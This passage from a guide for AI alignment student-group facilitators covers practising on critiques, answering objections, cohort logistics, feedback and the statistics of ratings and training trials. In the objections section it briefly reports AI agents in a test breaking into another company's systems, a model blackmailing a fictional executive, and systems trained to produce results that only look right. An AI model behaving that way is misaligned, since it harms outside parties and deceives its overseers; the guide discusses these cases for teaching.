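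Research on teachers gives some support for admitting ignorance. *Teachers' intellectual humility benefits adolescents' interest and learning* (Porter, Leary and Cimpian, 2026) reports five studies of teachers who publicly admit confusion, ignorance and mistakes. The two pilot studies asked 231 adults and adolescents to imagine different teachers of a maths class, so they measured expectations rather than learning. Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open debate in universities, summarises research in which professors who modelled this behaviour increased college students' interest in the class and willingness to admit their own ignorance. *Developing intellectual humility in middle and high school students* (Porter and Valant, 2026) also advises teachers to model humility and reward curiosity.

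A school or university teacher who admits to not knowing something usually knows the rest of the subject well. Participants may react differently to a student facilitator who says "I don't know" five times in an hour. The research therefore supports admitting specific gaps, but it doesn't show that people learn well from someone who has many.

The culture around a teacher may help too. Another teacher in the university study, who isn't a mathematician, tells students so and says that everyone will work through the maths together. Senior staff in that department also say openly that they aren't maths specialists. An alignment group could create a similar culture by having its best-informed facilitator use the first training session to describe a question that left them stuck.

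### Practising on critiques

EA Virtual Programs let facilitators practise answering objections in an optional training session on common criticisms. Trainees split into small groups, where one person played a participant who raised a criticism and the others had to respond. McCurdy highly recommended the session to anyone facilitating the introductory course.

Of the eighteen people who suggested improvements, three wanted someone to moderate the practice, three wanted more structure, and two wanted more guidance on playing the devil's advocate. Nine people said what had been least valuable, and two of them complained that discussions ran long. McCurdy planned to assign moderators and add instructions for the devil's advocate.

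The trainees' trouble with playing devil's advocate matters more than the timing. Someone who accepts an argument tends to raise objections they already know how to answer, so facilitators may get good at answering objections that no serious critic would make. An alignment group could invite a real sceptic, perhaps a doctoral student in machine learning who finds the subject overblown, or give the devil's advocate a page of quotations from Trötzmüller's interviews.

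The session's suggested replies prepare trainees for objections that have answers. A group could add a round in which the trainer picks an objection with no agreed answer, and trainees practise restating it, finding the premise it rests on and admitting what they don't know. They would get feedback on whether the sceptic felt understood, not on whether they won the argument.

### "A language model only predicts text, so it has no goals"

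This objection contains a factual mistake, a real disagreement and a fair criticism of some course material, so the facilitator needs to separate them.

At full strength, it begins with how developers train a language model. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next piece of text). If it gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its loss, or penalty, is

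−ln *p*.

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The formula has no term for money, power or survival. When a chatbot writes that it doesn't want to be switched off, it may be imitating characters in stories. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees argued that being switched off can't be part of a model's objective unless somebody builds it into the training. If so, arguments about AI systems pursuing dangerous goals would not apply to these models.

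The factual mistake is in the word "only". Developers of modern chatbots and agents start with text prediction but don't stop there. They go on to reward whole answers that people prefer, or completed tasks such as a program that passes its tests. This later training changes the model so as to increase

the expected value of *R*,

where *R* is the reward for the answer or the finished task. The reward depends on a result, so training favours whatever behaviour produces that result, including persistence when the first attempt fails. A facilitator who read last week's material on human feedback can explain this much.

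The objection also assumes that a system trained to predict text can't behave as though it had goals. But to predict well what a determined person would write next, a system needs some representation of what that person is trying to do. A system that tries several ways around an obstacle can cause trouble whether or not it wants anything, just as a chess program can beat someone without wanting to win.

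Researchers disagree about what such an objection implies. One view in *Why AI risk might be solved* is that many classic arguments assume a system with a separate objective and a model of the world, which may be a poor description of future AI. On this view, systems trained by reward look more like a collection of rules of thumb that tend to earn high reward. These rules may become more general as the systems improve without ever turning into one fixed goal. People are an example, since others can persuade them to pursue different goals. If this is right, the participant has found a real weakness in the classic argument, though a system that follows rules of thumb could still do harm in situations its developers never tested.

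The data scientist's criticism of her course's language was fair. The course described a system as "deceiving" its developers, but she thought the people judging its images had labelled them badly. A facilitator can ask the group to restate the argument without words such as "want" and "deceive". In her example, training rewarded results that looked right to the people judging them, so the system produced results that looked right but weren't. This describes the same problem without requiring the group to agree about the machine's intentions.

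Nobody yet knows whether current systems have anything like stable goals that carry over from one situation to another. For the following week, someone could look up how developers trained one chatbot and report which parts of the training rewarded prediction and which rewarded results.

### "Bad behaviour appears only in artificial tests"

In 2022 one of Trötzmüller's interviewees asked for examples of AI systems that had already gone wrong, because the case for the risk seemed to consist of big arguments without specifics. Researchers have since published many tests in which models misbehaved, and the strongest form of the objection is now that they invent strange situations, try many of them and publish the most alarming results. On this view, a model that blackmails a fictional executive may only be continuing a story that obviously calls for blackmail, and the test doesn't show how the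 model would behave in other situations.

The objection challenges two premises. The first is that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere, and the second is that behaviour in tests has consequences outside them. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. This supports the second premise far more than the first.

A participant could correctly reply that this was still a test. But the agents broke into a real company, so the effects of such behaviour do not always stay inside the test.

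The incident leaves several questions open:

- Would the agents have behaved this way in ordinary use? Developers may give agents different instructions, tools and safeguards in a test from those in a released product.
- Why did they do it? The agents may have been pursuing the task that OpenAI set, or they may have misjudged where the test ended, and these explanations call for different remedies.
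- How often does it happen? Incidents can't give a rate without a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong.
- Could it lead to a catastrophe? Breaking into a company is a long way from the outcomes that the course's most serious arguments describe.

Researchers can repeat a test and count the failures to get a failure rate. But a participant who distrusts artificial tests will distrust that rate too, and the facilitator should admit that a single real incident doesn't provide a better one.

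As of October 2026, the facilitator can therefore accurately say that behaviour which began in a test has reached real systems, but that this incident can't show how common such behaviour is in everyday use. The participant may respond with a narrower objection, such as that agents attack real systems only when companies set them hacking tasks. The facilitator should welcome this objection because it is more precise and somebody can check it. One participant could look for published accounts of the incident and tell the group what instructions the agents had, which safeguards were off, and what the agents did that nobody had asked for.

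### Asking an AI model

Someone will usually suggest asking a chatbot. Chatbots' invented answers had misled some of the participants BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024. A participant in an earlier course used Claude as a tutor, explaining each idea in their own words and asking for corrections. They found this very helpful, although Claude was too positive and missed some mistakes.

Current models are much more capable, but no published test seems to measure how often they get alignment questions wrong. A fluent answer could impress a student and still contain a mistake a specialist would notice, so the facilitator shouldn't judge it by how convincing it sounds.

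Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If each claim had, say, an independent 97% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims would have only about a 74% chance of containing no mistakes. The facilitator should therefore ask for a short answer with a source, and have somebody open the source to check that it supports the claim.

How much a model helps depends on the objection. If an answer exists, the model will often find it quickly. If experts disagree, it can list their positions, but its summary may misrepresent how evenly they are divided. If the course material is wrong, the model may repeat the mistake, because it probably learned from many texts with the same argument. It may also favour whichever view the question implies. A facilitator can check for this by having two participants ask separately, one for the best case for the objection and the other for the best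 case against it. If both answers sound convincing, the group still has to judge between them.

The group should try to answer the objection itself before anyone asks an AI model. Ten minutes of discussion will show which premise people disagree about, and they will then ask the model a better question.

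## How are facilitators supported and assessed during the course?

Facilitators run into problems that neither training nor a guide can solve, such as a locked room, participants who stop coming, or an exam on the day of the session. An organiser usually has to help, which takes a lot of time in a large programme. According to Jones, BlueDot's core team received about 300 requests by email and 250 through Slack during its March 2024 course, not counting questions that participants asked their own facilitators.

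The main organiser of the 2021 Cambridge course did much of the administration without a proper team. During the seven weeks, this work was mostly finding other cohorts for people who had missed a session, supporting facilitators and arranging talks. The organiser later thought that a team with clearly defined roles could have avoided many of the course's mistakes.

### Help between sessions

Facilitators can use regular check-ins to mention problems that seem too small for a message. The day after the first session is a good time for the first check-in, because the facilitator still remembers who said nothing and has seven weeks left to help that person join in. Fifteen minutes is probably enough to ask who spoke least, who was absent and which questions the facilitator couldn't answer.

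Facilitators can also help each other in a shared channel. If Monday's facilitator reports that an exercise took twice as long as planned, Thursday's can shorten it. BlueDot's facilitators had a channel like this in 2024, but some found Slack overwhelming, and one complained about how long it took to work out which messages mattered. Four facilitators on one campus are unlikely to have this problem, but several groups sharing a channel might. If so, an organiser could post a weekly message listing the changes everyone needs to know about, and make the rest optional.

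Organisers can also take over the rooms and food, as Harvard's did. This is harder in a new group. The founders of the University of British Columbia group chose not to become an official university club because of the bureaucracy, and then struggled all year to find venues. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* advises others to do whatever it takes to book good rooms early. As their team grew, the founders gave each programme its own lead and stopped inviting everybody to the weekly leadership meeting, so facilitators in a group like this know whom to ask about practical problems, such as a missing projector, and have one less meeting to attend.

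### Two facilitators per cohort

MIT AI Alignment pairs facilitators for its term-time sections of about ten, but not for its smaller online sections in summer. It doesn't explain the difference or report which arrangement works better. With two facilitators, one can lead while the other watches for people who want to speak. A recent graduate can lead with an experienced partner ready to step in if the group reaches a wrong conclusion, and the session can still go ahead if either facilitator is ill.

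The same two people could instead lead separate cohorts of five. If the participants did all the talking in a 90-minute meeting, each would have 18 minutes to speak rather than 9. But dropout is a bigger problem for small cohorts. If half the participants leave, as in Georgia Tech's technical cohorts, a cohort of ten still has five people, which is a good size for a discussion, but a cohort of five has only two or three. Pairing facilitators therefore makes most sense for a group that expects many participants to leave or has new facilitators to train.

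Co-facilitators need to agree in advance on who does what. Otherwise, two well-read facilitators may debate each other while the participants listen. They could take turns leading activities, while the other speaks only to correct a mistake or bring a participant into the discussion.

### Absences and shrinking cohorts

A group with one facilitator per cohort will probably need a reserve facilitator. If each facilitator has an independent 5% chance of missing any given session, a group with four cohorts has about an 81% chance of at least one absence over eight weekly sessions. The 5% figure is illustrative, but it seems low for students, who have exams and catch winter colds.

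After their 2021 course, the Cambridge organisers considered having reserve facilitators, and in 2024 one facilitator asked for BlueDot's website to help them find cover. Jones was unsure whether BlueDot should encourage swaps, and participants lose something when a stranger leads the session. A campus group can reduce this loss by having the reserve visit each cohort early in the course.

A cohort can also fail even if its facilitator attends every week. In 2021, a few of the roughly 33 Cambridge cohorts gradually lost all their participants, and the organisers hoped to prevent this in future partly by choosing and training facilitators better. But facilitators may not have been the main cause. The scheduling tool had caused serious trouble for people outside British Summer Time, and cohorts spread across distant time zones found it hard to rearrange sessions. When a cohort empties, it helps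 to find out why before blaming the facilitator.

The organisers also thought they had reacted too slowly. They emailed everyone a form for dropping out after the first week but did little to follow up with people who missed several sessions. For the next round, they planned to move participants out of badly matched cohorts and offer anyone left in a very small cohort a place in another. They would also discuss with the facilitator what had gone wrong and what to do next. The facilitator might, for example, join an advanced cohort as a participant.

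BlueDot staff routinely do this kind of monitoring. They review past attendance to find cohorts that are getting too small, and expected attendance to find sessions that will be small in the coming week. They then move people in or disband the cohort. In March 2024 they generally limited cohorts to eight or nine people, but allowed more when many participants were asking for a new time. Staff had to handle about 158 of the 1,052 switching requests themselves. These were the difficult cases, and staff often had to choose between an oversized cohort and one at the wrong level.

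A student group with two cohorts has far fewer options, so it needs to act before a cohort collapses. The figures below show how quickly the risk grows, assuming each remaining member independently has a 70% chance of attending.

| Members still in the cohort | Chance that fewer than three attend a session |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 4 | 35% |

A cohort that has fallen to five participants can expect about one such session in the next six weeks, and a cohort of four can expect two. It is therefore reasonable to consider a merger when a cohort falls to five. BlueDot's participants disliked being reshuffled before their projects in March 2024, so it is probably best to merge two whole cohorts and keep both facilitators.

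Removing absent people automatically is riskier. In the same course, BlueDot introduced software to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row. A bug caused it to email some participants wrongly telling them they were off the course, and staff spent a lot of time sorting out the confusion. Jones saw no clear fall in absences, though the bug may have hidden one. An organiser with 20 participants can write to absent participants instead and ask whether they want to continue.

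### Outside help from Kairos

Most of the outside support for student groups comes from Kairos, through its Pathfinder programme. Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* lists 65 organisers in the autumn 2025 round and says the programme has helped start more than 40 groups. Pathfinder now takes more than 100 organisers a semester. Kairos' *Head of Groups*, a job advert that closed on 25 September 2026, says its network has nearly 100 groups, with $9.5 million to fund their work over the next two years. Kairos has raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

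When the programme launched in July 2025, Kairos offered each group an initial $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget the organiser would write with a mentor's help. Organisers also get a Slack community and a resource centre with dozens of articles on running a group. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* also mentions workshops on skills such as facilitating in-person courses, which are the part of the programme most relevant to facilitators.

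Mentors are organisers, typically with at least a year's experience. Kairos asks them for three weekly one-hour calls, then a call every month or two. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* set the opening event for 7 August 2026. If the weekly calls began soon afterwards, they would have ended about a month before MIT's course started in the week of 28 September. An organiser on that timetable would get a lot of help with planning but might speak to a mentor only once or twice during the eight weeks of discussions.

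Pathfinder is also for organisers, so a student who only facilitates benefits indirectly. A mentor can suggest what to do about a cohort that never argues, but normally won't have watched it meet. Kairos is considering regional organisers who would each serve several groups, and residencies in which organisers learn from other groups. A regional organiser could visit sessions at several universities, which a mentor on a monthly call can't do.

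An organiser at Durham University valued the programme's personal feedback over several weeks, and one at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil believed their group would not exist without the programme. Kairos chose these testimonials for its own website, so they show what the programme can do at its best. The founders of the University of British Columbia group, writing independently, say the programme's predecessor helped them apply for funding, plan the year and set up their systems.

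### Handing over to the next facilitators

Organisers from 13 groups agreed that finding successors was a significant challenge. The founders at British Columbia knew from the start that they would graduate within a year, but still found it hard. They advise organisers to talk individually to their most engaged members, and to have everyone on the team document their role before the academic year ends.

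Their experience also gives a rare figure for how many participants go on to facilitate. The group accepted 32 people in its first term, divided into four cohorts, and only one of them wanted to facilitate in the second term. At that rate, each new facilitator would have to serve for four terms to keep the number of cohorts constant. The shortage mattered less than it might have because the group ran only two cohorts in its second term, when applications fell from 58 to 26. One group in one term is very little evidence, but the figure suggests that organisers should ask people early rather than wait for volunteers.

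Good facilitators may also leave sooner than they used to. Kairos once estimated that the most talented people in its programmes would take one to three years to start making a difference in the field. It now estimates five to nine months for the most promising, some of whom have left university to do so. These estimates are based on Kairos's own observations, but groups have seen people leave early. One of the two founders at British Columbia spent the second semester at a research fellowship in London. The rest of the team could take on her responsibilities because the programme leads needed little oversight.

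Written notes can pass on the practical side of facilitating. The most useful are probably session plans with actual timings, and the questions that stumped the facilitator, along with any answers found later. But a newcomer can't learn from notes how long to let a silence last. An outgoing facilitator can teach that by co-leading the last few weeks of a course with their successor. The successor would lead one of those sessions and get feedback from the outgoing facilitator.

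### Finding out how sessions are going

Many programmes ask for feedback only at the end, when it is too late to help the people who give it. The organisers of the 2021 Cambridge course could have learned that participants were skipping the exercises by asking one question in the second week, with five weeks left to respond. The table lists some quicker methods, with response times a student group could aim for.

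| Method | What it shows | Who acts on it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form after each session | What confused participants and what they would change | The facilitator, or an organiser if the complaint is about the facilitator | Before the next session |
| Visit by an observer | Who speaks, and how the facilitator handles silence and mistakes | The facilitator, after talking to the observer | The same evening |
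| Recording | The same things, with exact timings | The facilitator, or whoever writes the session plan | Within a few days |
| Lead cohort | Where the session plan fails | Whoever writes the session plan | Before the other cohorts meet |

A feedback form can be as short as two questions. "What is still unclear?" covers understanding, and "Did you get to say what you wanted to?" covers participation. The facilitator can respond to answers to the first question at the start of the next session, which also shows participants that somebody reads the forms. In a cohort of six, however, the facilitator can often guess who wrote each form. For example, a complaint about too much mathematics probably came from the philosophy student. Participants who realise this may be polite instead of honest. Sending the forms to an organiser, who passes on the main points, gives them a little more protection.

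Observers can notice problems that participants can't report, such as a wrong explanation that everybody believed. An observer who knows the subject should write down any mistakes and roughly how long each person spoke. Week two or three is a good time to visit, since people have settled in but the facilitator still has time to change how they run the sessions. A visit takes about two hours, including half an hour to talk afterwards. Facilitators could observe each other for free, though two people with similar knowledge may miss the same mistake.

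Observers can watch a recording instead of attending the session. Jones reports that recordings of lead cohorts in March 2024 helped BlueDot learn that small and large cohorts wanted different formats. BlueDot then changed its training to tell facilitators explicitly that they could adjust the length of activities. Poor sound in some recordings also helped persuade BlueDot to pay for better microphones. Seven people claimed a total of about £261, and Jones thought the sound in the lead cohorts seemed to improve. However, people who already fear looking stupid may say less when they are recorded. The facilitator should ask permission each time and explain who will watch.

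A lead cohort meets before the others each week, so that the session plan can be tested and corrected. BlueDot's first lead cohort of the March 2024 course met on 27 February, five days before the official start. The method works as follows:

1. The lead cohort uses the draft session plan.
2. Its participants and facilitator comment on the plan, and staff may watch the recording.
3. Staff correct the plan.
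4. The remaining cohorts use the corrected version later in the week.

BlueDot used its lead cohorts to find and replace voting statements that produced too much agreement, though Jones still thought the replacements needed to be more controversial. BlueDot had clearer success correcting its opening event, which it ran twice for different time zones. Staff tried to cover too much in the first session, which also began with technical faults. They then changed the plan to focus on meeting people and doing the first exercises, and the second session went much better.

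A student group with two cohorts can do the same by meeting on Monday and Thursday and correcting the plan in between. It should mostly fix things that are clearly wrong, such as an instruction nobody understood, because one quiet Monday may have more to do with the people than the plan. An experienced facilitator on Monday will notice more faults, but may work around them so smoothly that a beginner on Thursday still gets stuck. The Monday facilitator therefore needs to report every change they made, including the ones that took no effort.

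### Why ratings mislead

Organisers may want to use participants' ratings to decide who should facilitate again. But with only a few people in each cohort, ratings vary a lot by chance. Suppose that six participants rate their facilitator out of ten and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the average, which measures how much it would typically vary from one set of six raters to another, is

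1 / √6 ≈ 0.41.

Comparing two facilitators combines the uncertainty in both averages, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.41² + 0.41²) ≈ 0.58.

If one facilitator averages 8.5 and another 8.0, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 points in favour of the lower-rated facilitator to 1.8 points in favour of the higher-rated one, so the organiser has learned almost nothing about who is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real half-point difference, the organiser would need about 63 ratings for each facilitator. At six ratings per cohort, each facilitator would have to lead more than ten cohorts, which few students will ever do.

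Ranking a whole team makes the problem worse. If ten equally good facilitators each receive six such ratings, chance alone will separate the highest average from the lowest by about 1.3 points. An organiser could easily praise one facilitator and drop another who was just as good.

One harsh participant can also lower a facilitator's average rating. If five people give a 9 and the sixth gives a 4, the average falls from 9 to about 8.2. BlueDot saw something similar in the ratings of its readings. Most very low ratings came from people who found a reading too easy or too hard, in roughly equal numbers, and a single participant gave most of the rest. An average would hide these differences, so a low rating is much more useful with a sentence explaining it.

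Collecting ratings over several terms makes facilitators' averages more reliable. Suppose their true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, another invented figure. With six ratings each, only about 35% of the variation in their observed averages would reflect real differences, so a facilitator who scored a point above the others would probably be only about a third of a point better. After four cohorts and 24 ratings, the share would rise to about 68%. These estimates are optimistic, because participants in the same cohort influence each other's opinions, and people who disliked the facilitator may have left before the survey.

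An organiser deciding whether to invite a facilitator back should therefore rely more on an observer's notes than on ratings. An observer might note that the facilitator corrected nobody when the group confused the reward model with the chatbot. That is a specific fault the facilitator can fix, and identifying it doesn't depend on an average score. Ratings are still useful as a warning. If four of six people give a facilitator 3 out of 10, someone should visit the next session.

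### A fair test of training

Ratings are also a poor way to find out whether training works. A better way would be a randomised trial that delays training for half the facilitators until after the course and measures what participants learn. Each facilitator would lead one cohort. All facilitators would get the same session plans and support during the course, so that training was the only planned difference between the two groups, which was not the case in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

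The number of participants depends on the size of the effect the organisers want to detect. With a two-sided test at the 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real), each half of the trial needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

participants, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations of participants' scores. For *d* = 0.4, this comes to about 98.

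That calculation treats participants as independent, but members of a cohort share a facilitator and hear the same discussions, so their scores will tend to be similar. The intra-cohort correlation measures this as the share of the variation in scores that lies between cohorts. If it is 0.1 and each cohort has six members, the organisers must multiply the number of participants by the design effect:

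1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5.

The trial now needs about 147 participants in each half, or 25 cohorts, so it would have 50 cohorts and 300 participants in total. No alignment course seems to have published an intra-cohort correlation, so 0.1 is a guess, and the required sample size depends heavily on it.

| Intra-cohort correlation | Design effect | Cohorts in each half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 21 |
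| 0.1 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 33 |

Very few groups could run this trial alone. Georgia Tech ran 16 introductory cohorts in 2024–25, so it would need just over three years, and the curriculum would probably change in that time. But 25 groups with two cohorts each could finish in one term. Kairos works with nearly 100 groups, so it is the obvious organisation to coordinate the trial. Each group would randomly choose which of its two facilitators to train first, so that differences between universities wouldn't distort the comparison.

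Testing participants at the start would reduce the number of cohorts needed. If starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.6, both between cohorts and within them, adjusting for starting scores would cut the number needed by 36%, to about 16 cohorts in each half. The final test should ask participants to briefly explain ideas that people often confuse and to assess an objection that is new to them. The markers shouldn't know which facilitators had been trained. Marking 300 answer sheets at five minutes each would take 25 hours.

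Organisers would also have to test people who dropped out. If trained facilitators were better at keeping weaker participants in the course, comparing only those who finished could make the training look harmful. Facilitators on the same campus will probably talk, and trained ones might spoil the comparison by sharing what they had learned. Organisers should therefore ask them to keep the training materials to themselves until the course ends, and afterwards ask the untrained facilitators what they had heard.

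An effect of 0.4 standard deviations would be a good result for a few hours of training. If the true effect were half that size, the trial would need four times as many cohorts, about 200. A trial with 50 cohorts could therefore show no clear difference even if the training helped a little. Organisers would still learn more from it than from another survey of whether trainees enjoyed the workshop.
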